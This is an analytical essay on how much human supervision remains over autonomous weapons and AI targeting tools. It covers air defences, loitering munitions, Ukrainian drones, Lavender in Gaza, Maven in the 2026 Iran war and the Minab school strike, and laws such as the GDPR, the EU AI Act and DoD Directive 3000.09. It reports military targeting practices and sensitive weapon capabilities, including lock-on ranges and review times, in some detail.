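Phalanx can decide quickly because it makes only a few checks on its target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) reports that it checks whether an object is approaching, is on a path to the ship, and is moving at a speed within set limits. Close-range guns seldom check whether an object is friendly. Larger systems usually do, by sending a coded signal, but a friendly aircraft may fail to reply, as the Tornado did in 2003.

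### Who chooses the mode

Air-defence systems typically let the crew choose how much to leave to the computer. In manual mode, the crew pick the target and order the launch, using the computer's tracks and calculations. In semi-automatic mode, the computer also ranks the targets and proposes engagements but cannot fire until someone approves. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless someone stops it. Semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and automatic mode to level 6.

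A commander decides whether to activate the system and can still stop it afterwards. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-range guns normally run in automatic mode, because they are a ship's last defence. With Patriot or Israel's Iron Dome, the choice of mode depends on how imminent the threat is and what else is in the sky. The US Navy's Aegis system has a fully automatic mode reserved for defending the ship against cruise missiles.

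The modes can differ less than they seem to. Bode and Watts point out that when a system works at machine speed, the operator has so little time that the power to approve can become a time-limited veto.

Data on how many hours crews spend in each mode and how often they refuse a launch would help show whether supervision has declined. Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little public information even to compare the rules under which different systems operate.

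Once switched on, vehicle protection systems fire without waiting for the crew's approval. They detect a rocket flying at a tank and fire at it, usually within a fraction of a second. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy fires from at least 400 metres away, so waiting for a human decision would defeat its purpose. The crew can switch the system off, but they supervise it mainly by deciding when to turn it on. That decision matters most when soldiers or civilians are near the tank, since many of these systems use explosives.

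### Weapons that search for their targets

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Israel developed Harpy, one of the earliest, to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, people set the area where it may attack. Harpy flies there, switches on a sensor that detects radar signals, and attacks a radar that matches its instructions. Nobody approves the individual target. Harpy therefore fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system, one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after someone activates it.

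Harpy's successors, Harop and Harpy NG, partly returned control to human operators. Both can run automatically or with an operator who watches through the sensors and can call off an attack until a few seconds before impact. In 2017, the automatic mode seemed to be only for attacks on air defences. Azerbaijan reportedly kept an operator in the loop when it used Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2016.

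The United States, Britain and Germany began developing loitering weapons that could attack by themselves, but cancelled the programs. Cost, technical problems and controversy over automatic targeting all contributed. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times.

Customers also insisted on more supervision for the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that detects people by their heat and movement. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, designed it to find, warn and shoot intruders without human help. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes, so DODAAM added a mode in which an operator must enter a password before the gun can fire. The company said that all its users had chosen this mode. This claim comes from the manufacturer, but it fits the evidence from the cancelled programmes that armed forces have sometimes wanted less automation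 than engineers could offer.

Many newer attack drones automate final guidance, the last stage of flight to the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, whose operator flew the drone and chose the target. The drone could then pursue that target by itself, even if it lost the radio link. This makes it a semi-autonomous weapon system, which engages only targets or groups of targets that a person has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles have worked in a similar way for decades. If the link fails during final guidance, the operator cannot call off the attack, even if a civilian walks into view.

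### The 2017 inventory

Boulanin and Verbruggen compiled the best-known inventory of military systems with some autonomous function for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). By April 2017 it covered 381 systems, of which 175 were armed. Autonomy was most often used for movement rather than targeting.

In a year-long study, researchers found 154 systems that automated at least part of targeting, including 24 that were unarmed or possibly unarmed, such as surveillance drones. Of the remaining 130, 50 only advised a human operator, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and the role of the other 31 was unclear. The share of these weapons that could attack by themselves was therefore between 38% and 62%, a range the researchers could not narrow using public sources.

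Most of the 49 systems protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. At least 89 countries owned automatic air-defence systems. The inventory also listed 17 vehicle protection systems, of which seven were in use, and three sentry guns. Only four operational loitering munitions, all Israeli, could find and attack targets entirely by themselves.

These counts are a useful but incomplete baseline. SIPRI concentrated on 12 large arms-producing countries and left out most guided missiles and torpedoes because there were too many to study. It also counted models rather than individual weapons, so a hundred Phalanx guns counted the same as one experimental robot.

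The target-recognition software of the time was crude. It compared a radar, heat or sound signature with a stored library, a method dating from the 1970s, and made many more false detections in bad weather or cluttered surroundings. Sentry guns were the only weapons that used it to detect people, and they could not tell soldiers from civilians. Machine learning for target recognition was still experimental. By 2025, drones in the war in Ukraine were carrying software that could recognise targets in camera images, so the inventory is a poor guide to what weapons can identify today.

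### Has practice lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts studied 28 air-defence systems and looked closely at four that had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that decades of use have gradually lowered the standard of human control that armed forces accept. Each round of automation responded to a faster threat and seemed reasonable by itself. Together, the changes moved operators from aiming weapons to watching screens, with tasks that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". No government announced a lower standard, but in their account the people who build and operate these systems came to see the smaller role as normal, which could undercut diplomats trying to agree on a stricter standard.

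Some governments cite past practice in those talks. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, Watts quotes the American delegation at the United Nations as saying there was "substantial State practice" of using autonomous functions in weapons for decades. Air-defence systems can therefore serve as a precedent, but the quotation does not show that this precedent has persuaded anyone to accept less control over other weapons.

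Defenders of these systems reply that armed forces confined them to narrow, defensive and supervised settings, and Boulanin and Verbruggen's findings largely support this. Most of the weapons that could attack by themselves were defensive, worked under human supervision, and were meant to fire automatically only when people could not respond in time. A gun that shoots at fast objects heading for a warship does not need to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Defenders argue that people still make the important judgement when they decide where and when to switch the weapon on.

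Bode and Watts answer that preset limits can still work in unpredictable ways, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support this. The limits can also widen. Harpy attacks only radars, but it is an offensive weapon, and Harpy NG can search for nine hours. An upgraded version of the AK-630M, a Russian naval gun built to stop missiles, can also fire at people on shore, according to its exporter. A gun's original defensive purpose therefore gives little assurance about its future use, though being able to fire at people doesn't mean the upgraded gun would select them automatically.

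Automation gave operators less to do, but it did not necessarily reduce the number of mistakes they prevented. In July 1943, Allied gunners who aimed by hand shot down 23 of 144 American transport planes carrying paratroopers to Sicily. Those gunners had far more control over each shot than a Patriot crew, but they were tired, frightened and unable to tell whose aircraft were overhead.

Bode and Watts have good evidence that operators now do less. Their evidence that the accepted standard fell is weaker, because they infer the fall from the systems' features and from four systems chosen for their failures. Rules of engagement and training manuals from several decades would test this better, but armed forces keep most of them secret. The cancelled loitering weapons and the buyers of the Super aEgis II also suggest that acceptance of automatic missile defence did not quickly spread to weapons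 that target people or vehicles.

A later report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), examines the weapons where such a spread seems most likely. On the Red Cross's law and policy blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions already set problematic precedents for human control, and call for binding international rules.

### Why counting is hard

No newer inventory repeats SIPRI's count with the same definitions. The *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023), which accompanies Bode and Watts's report, covers a sample of 24 loitering munitions. SIPRI's count of four included only those that could attack by themselves, while the catalogue includes weapons with much less autonomy, so the two figures do not show a sixfold increase in six years. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports more producers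 from more countries, including China, Russia and Turkey. It comes from a campaign against such weapons and relies on selected examples, so it is better evidence that the technology is spreading than of how far it has spread.

The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its orders. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said the operator still decided whether to attack each target. Doctrine and the way Anduril set up the system, rather than any limit on the drone's abilities, kept a human in the loop.

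Suppose an army owns 10,000 such drones and requires an operator to approve every attack. If a general drops this requirement during a war, the army goes from no autonomous weapons to 10,000 without buying anything. A software update could have the same effect, and an inventory based on brochures would miss both changes. Weapons can also become less autonomous, as DODAAM's gun did when the company added a password.

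Even the definitions leave room for disagreement. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a specific group of targets that a person has selected, such as a formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If they then search the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the commander selected. Inventories could reasonably differ on whether to call these drones semi-autonomous or autonomous.

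A better inventory would list both what each weapon can do by itself and how much of that its users currently allow. A weapon's capabilities are already hard to establish, and the limits its users set may be secret and can change from one mission to the next.

### Buying drones in bulk

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Albon (2024) reported in *Replicator gets $200 million in newly released defense spending bill* that the programme's first appropriation was much smaller than officials had predicted. A commentary in Defense One (2026) blames the programme's failure on persistent technical faults and drones that did not work well with existing command systems.

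The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which operates under Special Operations Command, succeeded Replicator. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the previous year's $225.9 million. Part of the increase probably reflects accounting. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request, which the official put at $53.6 billion, consolidates "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance.

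The funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon's overall plan relies on $350 billion from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In April, Breaking Defense (2026) described the prospects for such bills as dim and said the surge might last only one year.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the 12th combatant command, the highest level of operational headquarters in the US armed forces. A Senate committee had proposed a similar command in June. The start-up money for Hegseth's command is meant to come from a reconciliation bill, but *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in late October that the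 bill's passage was in doubt.

In early December the command was still a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and for the command to begin operating by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

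An unmanned drone may have a pilot who controls it throughout its flight, so this spending doesn't directly measure human supervision. But buying drones in bulk makes one pilot per drone expensive. An army that wants 1,000 drones in the air at once needs 1,000 pilots if each flies one, but 50 if each supervises 20. Anduril already advertises teams of drones "under the command of a single human operator". The Pentagon also plans to train more people for this work, and the November memo gave officials until 4 December to give the services direction on new robotics career fields.

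## Reports from recent wars

The people who know how soldiers supervise weapons in combat seldom speak freely. Armed forces defend their own conduct in their statements, manufacturers have products to sell, and officers who describe failures usually insist on anonymity, so nobody else can check their accounts. Leaked documents would often be better evidence, but they provide little of what the public knows about how people reviewed targets.

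The reports describe two ways human supervision weakens. In Ukraine, a drone may finish an attack alone after its pilot has chosen the target. In Gaza and Iran, people reportedly approved the attacks but may have had little time to judge them, or no independent information about them.

### Jamming and the end of the flight

Drones carry out 95% of strikes on the battlefield, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, whom Thomas (2026) quotes in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. That figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way. The pilot watches video from the drone and sends commands back, both by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the video breaks up or the commands don't arrive. The link tends to be weakest near the target, where the drone flies low and close to enemy jammers.

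Automatic final guidance lets a drone keep steering towards its target even if its link to the pilot fails. The pilot finds a target on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone steers itself for the final several hundred metres. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, reports that the software can lock on to people as well as vehicles. Ukraine's defence ministry describes a similar switch to autonomous control in its long-range drones, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Those drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads and rivers below them with stored images.

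With this kind of guidance, the pilot commits the weapon at lock-on, unless the link survives long enough to call off the attack. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, a drone that locks on from 500 metres and then loses its link flies for 20 seconds without supervision. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics says its modules can lock on from 2,000 metres, which would extend the unsupervised flight to 80 seconds. When pilots use a longer lock-on range, they have to decide earlier, and more can change before impact.

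Ukrainian manufacturers told Military Times that they leave the decision to strike to a person. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the drone company Aero Center, said that the operator always commands the final strike, to protect civilians. The companies have an interest in saying so, although Matviyuk also said that his company wants to use "the human element less and less" in the operator's job.

A pilot who gives the command may know little about the target. Radio Svoboda's Vasyl Martyshchenko quotes an operator who praised the software because it can detect a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. The remark comes from one enthusiastic, anonymous soldier and does not establish standard practice. But a pilot who relies on the software to point out the target has no independent view of it, and then also loses the chance to intervene.

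Evidence about Russian drones comes largely from Ukraine. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. The service was well placed to identify the drone's components because it could examine the wreckage, but it could not determine from the hardware what limits Russian forces set on the drone's use.

### How many drones, and how many pilots

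There is no reliable public figure for the share of drones with automatic guidance. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates its large-scale use to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front. By early 2026, NORDA Dynamics had reportedly delivered more than 50,000 modules. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites an unnamed defence source for the use of over 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and is capable of more than final guidance, because it can detect, track and engage targets by itself. However, the number launched does not show how often a person picked the target first.

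UNITED24 Media relays data suggesting that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times as effective. This figure is a best case, and it comes from Ukraine, which is offering the technology to its allies. If the figure were right, a novice who hit the target with 20 drones out of 100 when steering by hand would hit it with 80 using automatic guidance. A unit that kept steering by hand would need four times as many drones to do the same damage, which is the kind of pressure the competition theory describes.

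Software is much less reliable at finding targets than at following them. Matviyuk said that automatic targeting detects less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Ukrainian units therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to keep a person choosing the target while a machine flies the last stretch.

Ukraine has also responded to jamming with drones that keep the pilot in control. They trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and cannot be jammed. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Their pilots can, in principle, turn away at the last second. But the cable can snag or break, and Army Technology cites reports that such drones miss as much as 80% of the time. A cable is also useless for a Hornet flying 200 kilometres. The National Guard is only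 one part of Ukraine's forces, but its figures are good evidence that jamming does not always lead to autonomy.

Automatic guidance has spread to defence against other drones. JL (2026) reposts a New York Times report that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November 2025. Human pilots had flown such interceptors since August of that year. Locking onto the wrong target is less worrying here because the intended target has nobody aboard.

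The evidence on pilots who control several drones at once is thin. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit was attacking with groups of usually three drones, using software from the company Swarmer that lets the drones decide among themselves when each one strikes. Three people ran a mission that would otherwise have needed nine, which cut staffing from three people per drone to one. That is still far more than at Wing, where a single pilot oversees more than twenty delivery drones. The report describes only one unit, so it is weak evidence of practice in the rest of the army.

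### The Kargu-2 in Libya

One paragraph in a UN report, the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), led to headlines about the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The report covered fighting in 2020 between Libya's UN-recognised government and forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage.

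The panel wrote that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish attack drone. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operators.

This doesn't prove that a Kargu-2 attacked anyone by itself. The word "or" leaves open the possibility that the unmanned combat aircraft, which have remote pilots, carried out the attacks. A drone programmed to attack without a data link may still have had one, and a person may have been controlling the drone through it. Even if the link was off, the drone could have been pursuing a target its operator had already locked on to, as Ukrainian drones do. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone could also search for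 targets, but the phrase describes a capability rather than an observed attack.

The panel also did not say for certain that the drones killed anybody, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021). STM had a reputation to protect, so its denial doesn't settle the matter either. Data from the drone or testimony from its operator might settle it.

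### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

In Gaza, the dispute is about people who approved targets. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war, the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require anyone to check the underlying intelligence.

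According to Longreads (2024), one officer said that people often served as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. He used the time to check that the target was male. This check would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to Hamas.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites the investigation's 10% error rate. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. The officers said the army had calculated the rate by checking a sample by hand before approving Lavender for general use. An audit like this is a form of supervision, and more than Australia's government did before Robodebt. But the army reportedly learned that one name in ten was wrong and then reduced the individual checks that might have caught the errors.

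The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. According to the Inquirer, the military also says that the data is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. Both sides therefore agree that a person approved the targets, but they disagree about what the software did and how carefully the person checked.

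The claim of 20 seconds is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it rests on one officer's account of his own work early in the war. Common Dreams quotes a source called B. who spoke of "just a few seconds", but B. may be the same officer. But the officers were describing their own part in the bombing and had little to gain by making it sound careless. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing records of how long reviews took and how many targets officers rejected, though it is unlikely to do so during a war.

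A second system, Habsora or the Gospel, proposed buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report said the system generated targets "almost automatically". The best evidence of its pace comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine had produced 100 a day in the fighting of May 2021. He said the army attacked about half of them. Kochavi was praising the system, so he may have exaggerated. Reviewers did not necessarily reject the targets that the army didn't attack.

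### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States began its war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting decision-support system built by the company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video and put a yellow box around each. The user selects a target, compares the weapons that could reach it, and orders the strike in the same program. People used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

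Maven also includes Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, was in dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms. Reports differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both could be right, since a model can rank a list that other software or people have compiled. Even then, ranking affects which targets a busy officer looks at first.

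The pace was highest on the first day, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven. By 11 March the total exceeded 5,500, according to Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 in 38 days. After the first day, US forces therefore struck an average of about 410 targets a day until 11 March, and about 290 a day after that.

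DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Cooper also said "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". No public evidence contradicts this, but his statement leaves open how much the person deciding knew and how long the decision took. Cooper said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, but he was talking about sifting data, so the time people spent on approval may not have shrunk as much. Defense One, however, reports that Maven can move faster than people can validate its targets.

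In an army exercise in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. But most of the 2,000 were probably not examining targets. Drew Cukor, the retired colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If this applied to the older team, its analysis amounted to the work of 60 full-time people, and the new team would have a third as many people doing analysis, rather than a hundredth. Cukor was speaking loosely and has a programme to defend, but his point is a fair objection to judging supervision by headcount.

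### When the target list grows

A team has time to check only a limited number of targets properly. In a hypothetical example, 20 reviewers each work 12 hours a day, for a total of 240 hours, and a careful check takes one hour. If 1% of proposed targets are mistakes, a careful check is assumed to catch 80% of them, while a glance catches 10% and takes almost no time. None of these figures comes from a real unit, although the team is the same size as the one in the exercise.

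| Targets a day | Average time available for each | Share that gets a careful check | Mistaken targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 144 minutes | 100% | 0.2 |
| 240 | 60 minutes | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 24% | 7.3 |
| 2,000 | 7 minutes | 12% | 16.3 |

When a target list grows from 100 to 1,000, mistaken attacks rise about 37-fold, partly because the list is longer and partly because reviewers run out of time. Software that finds targets faster does not prevent this rise unless it also speeds up checking or proposes fewer mistaken targets. An army could also hire more reviewers, and would need 84 in total to check 1,000 targets carefully in a day.

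However, the number of strikes in a day can be a poor guide to the time available for review. The same 20 people could carefully check 7,200 targets in the 30 days before a war, far more than the United States struck on the first day in Iran. At the later rates of 290 to 410 strikes a day, they would need 5 to 15 more reviewers if every target was new. Careful review was therefore possible at the pace of strikes in Iran if the army had enough reviewers and used the time before the war.

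The reported practice in Gaza is harder to reconcile with careful review. The hypothetical team would need 154 days to review 37,000 names at an hour each, but less than one day at 20 seconds each.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles struck a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Other counts are higher. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible. By June, US officials had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a nearby Revolutionary Guard naval base.

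The building had once been part of the base. In a July 2026 letter, 25 U.S. senators summarised press reports on what went wrong. An analyst had noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a program not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. According to one report, the system also warned that intelligence on the targets was old, and people ignored the warnings for "expediency". Although the letter is official, it adds little independent confirmation because it relies on press reports based on anonymous sources.

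In March, former officials told Semafor that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg's sources gave the software a larger role, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). They said that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. These accounts are compatible. People failed to update a record, the software passed the site on as a target, and other people trusted the result. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment.

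The Minab case provides little evidence that a shortage of time caused the error. The school was on a list that planners had prepared before the war, as Senator Tim Kaine observed in a second U.S. Senate letter (2026). Semafor notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Such a reviewer could have spent all day on the file and still approved it. Recent satellite images showed the new wall and separate entrance, and the school had its own website. A few minutes checking independent information would probably have helped more than hours spent on the database.

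The military had few of the people most likely to look for that information. Military Times cites a report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, and the Pentagon's civilian protection centre by about 90%. Bloomberg's sources said civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the strike. An earlier team might also have missed the mistake, since it had been in the database for years.

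American forces made comparable mistakes before Maven was widely used. Crootof (2026) recalls a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence behind Minab, but argues that AI turned it into decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible for the campaign as a whole. To judge whether it applies to one building on a list prepared in advance, it would help to know how long the reviewers had and what they looked at.

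The answer may be in the findings of the military's own inquiry, which investigators submitted in April. The Pentagon had still not published them by late October. An official told CNN that the delay was needed to examine failures going back years, according to KEYT. A UN fact-finding mission has reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI could help if it compares old records with recent images, but it will repeat the reviewers' mistakes if it relies on the same database they do.

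Central Command may find it difficult to tell whether such changes work. After American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, a military spokesperson told Airwars that the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes did, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without machine learning. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that an early version of Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the United States tried it. Harm increased, but Washington had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which alone could explain the rise.

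## What laws, directives and contracts require of the human

Written rules are dated, so they can show whether governments have come to require less human supervision, even where nobody recorded what supervisors did. They are weaker evidence of what happens in practice. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report in which officials said the Pentagon's AI weapons and other AI projects did not always closely follow its guidelines.

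### Automated decisions in Europe and Britain

The best-known civilian rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand that a human intervene.

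Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but a lender doesn't necessarily avoid it by having a clerk confirm every refusal that its software proposes. European data protection regulators said in 2018 guidance that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

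Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the clerk who clicks "Confirm" would probably not count as a human decision-maker in Britain either.

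For most automated decisions in Britain, the law now guarantees human review only after the decision and only for people who ask. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 applicants. If 10 ask for a review and the reviewer makes no mistakes, 10 get their loans. A hurried clerk who checked every refusal in advance and caught a fifth of the errors would have helped 20. If 40 applicants asked, review on request would help more people than the clerk. The change reduces the number of decisions that need a human, but its effect on errors depends on how many people ask for a review and how careful the earlier checks were.

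The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the design of systems rather than individual decisions. Under Article 14, companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover most of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for effective supervision, but the Act does not set a minimum review time or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

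Article 14 is most specific about software that identifies people from a distance, such as by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. Checking separately matters as much as having two people. If each independently catches 80% of false matches, 4% get past both, compared with 20% if the second person copies the first.

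The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The EU has not weakened the requirements of Article 14, but companies can sell high-risk systems without meeting them until the new dates.

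### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. If a policy bans only fully automated decisions, an agency can comply by adding a person who changes nothing. When policies let staff override an algorithm, staff often override it in the wrong cases. Some policies demand "meaningful" oversight and rely on training or explanations to achieve it, but neither has worked reliably in experiments.

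Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems easier to defend. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that its staff can actually oversee it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

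The evidence supports a weaker version of the first charge. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed a discriminatory AI's recommendations, and Polish job centres almost never overruled their software. But hotline staff in Allegheny County did resist wrong risk scores, probably because they had information of their own. The general claim that people cannot provide this oversight is therefore too strong, though an agency has little reason to assume that its own staff can. The second charge is harder to test, because that requires knowing whether an agency would have dropped the algorithm without the promise of oversight. It has some support from an experiment described on Oxford Law Blogs, in which human involvement increased the uptake of automated decisions.

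Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that besides catching errors, a person may explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity or slow the process down. Someone who rarely corrects a benefits algorithm could still be valuable to a claimant who wants to be heard. They conclude that lawmakers should say which job they want done and equip the person for it. These other jobs are a good reason to keep people involved, but they don't justify policies that promise fewer errors.

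Johann Laux (2023) would keep human oversight but build in distrust of the overseers too, for example through fixed terms, group decisions and court review. Green's remedy may also need checks after a system is approved. Australia's welfare department kept using income averaging despite the tribunal's rulings against it, and an agency might similarly ignore later evidence against a system it had won approval for.

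### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued as deputy defence secretary in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

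This standard does not always require a person to approve each shot, because the directive allows autonomous weapon systems, which can fire without it. An officer exercises judgement by deciding where a gun may fire, at what kind of object and for how long, even if the gun then selects every target. In 2018 the United States told other governments that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control.

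The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have meant only that a person decides to activate the weapon.

The directive relies heavily on approval in advance. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that operators have adequate training. This supervision of the design could be more thorough than anything an operator can do in ten seconds, but it cannot take account of what is in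 front of the weapon on a particular day.

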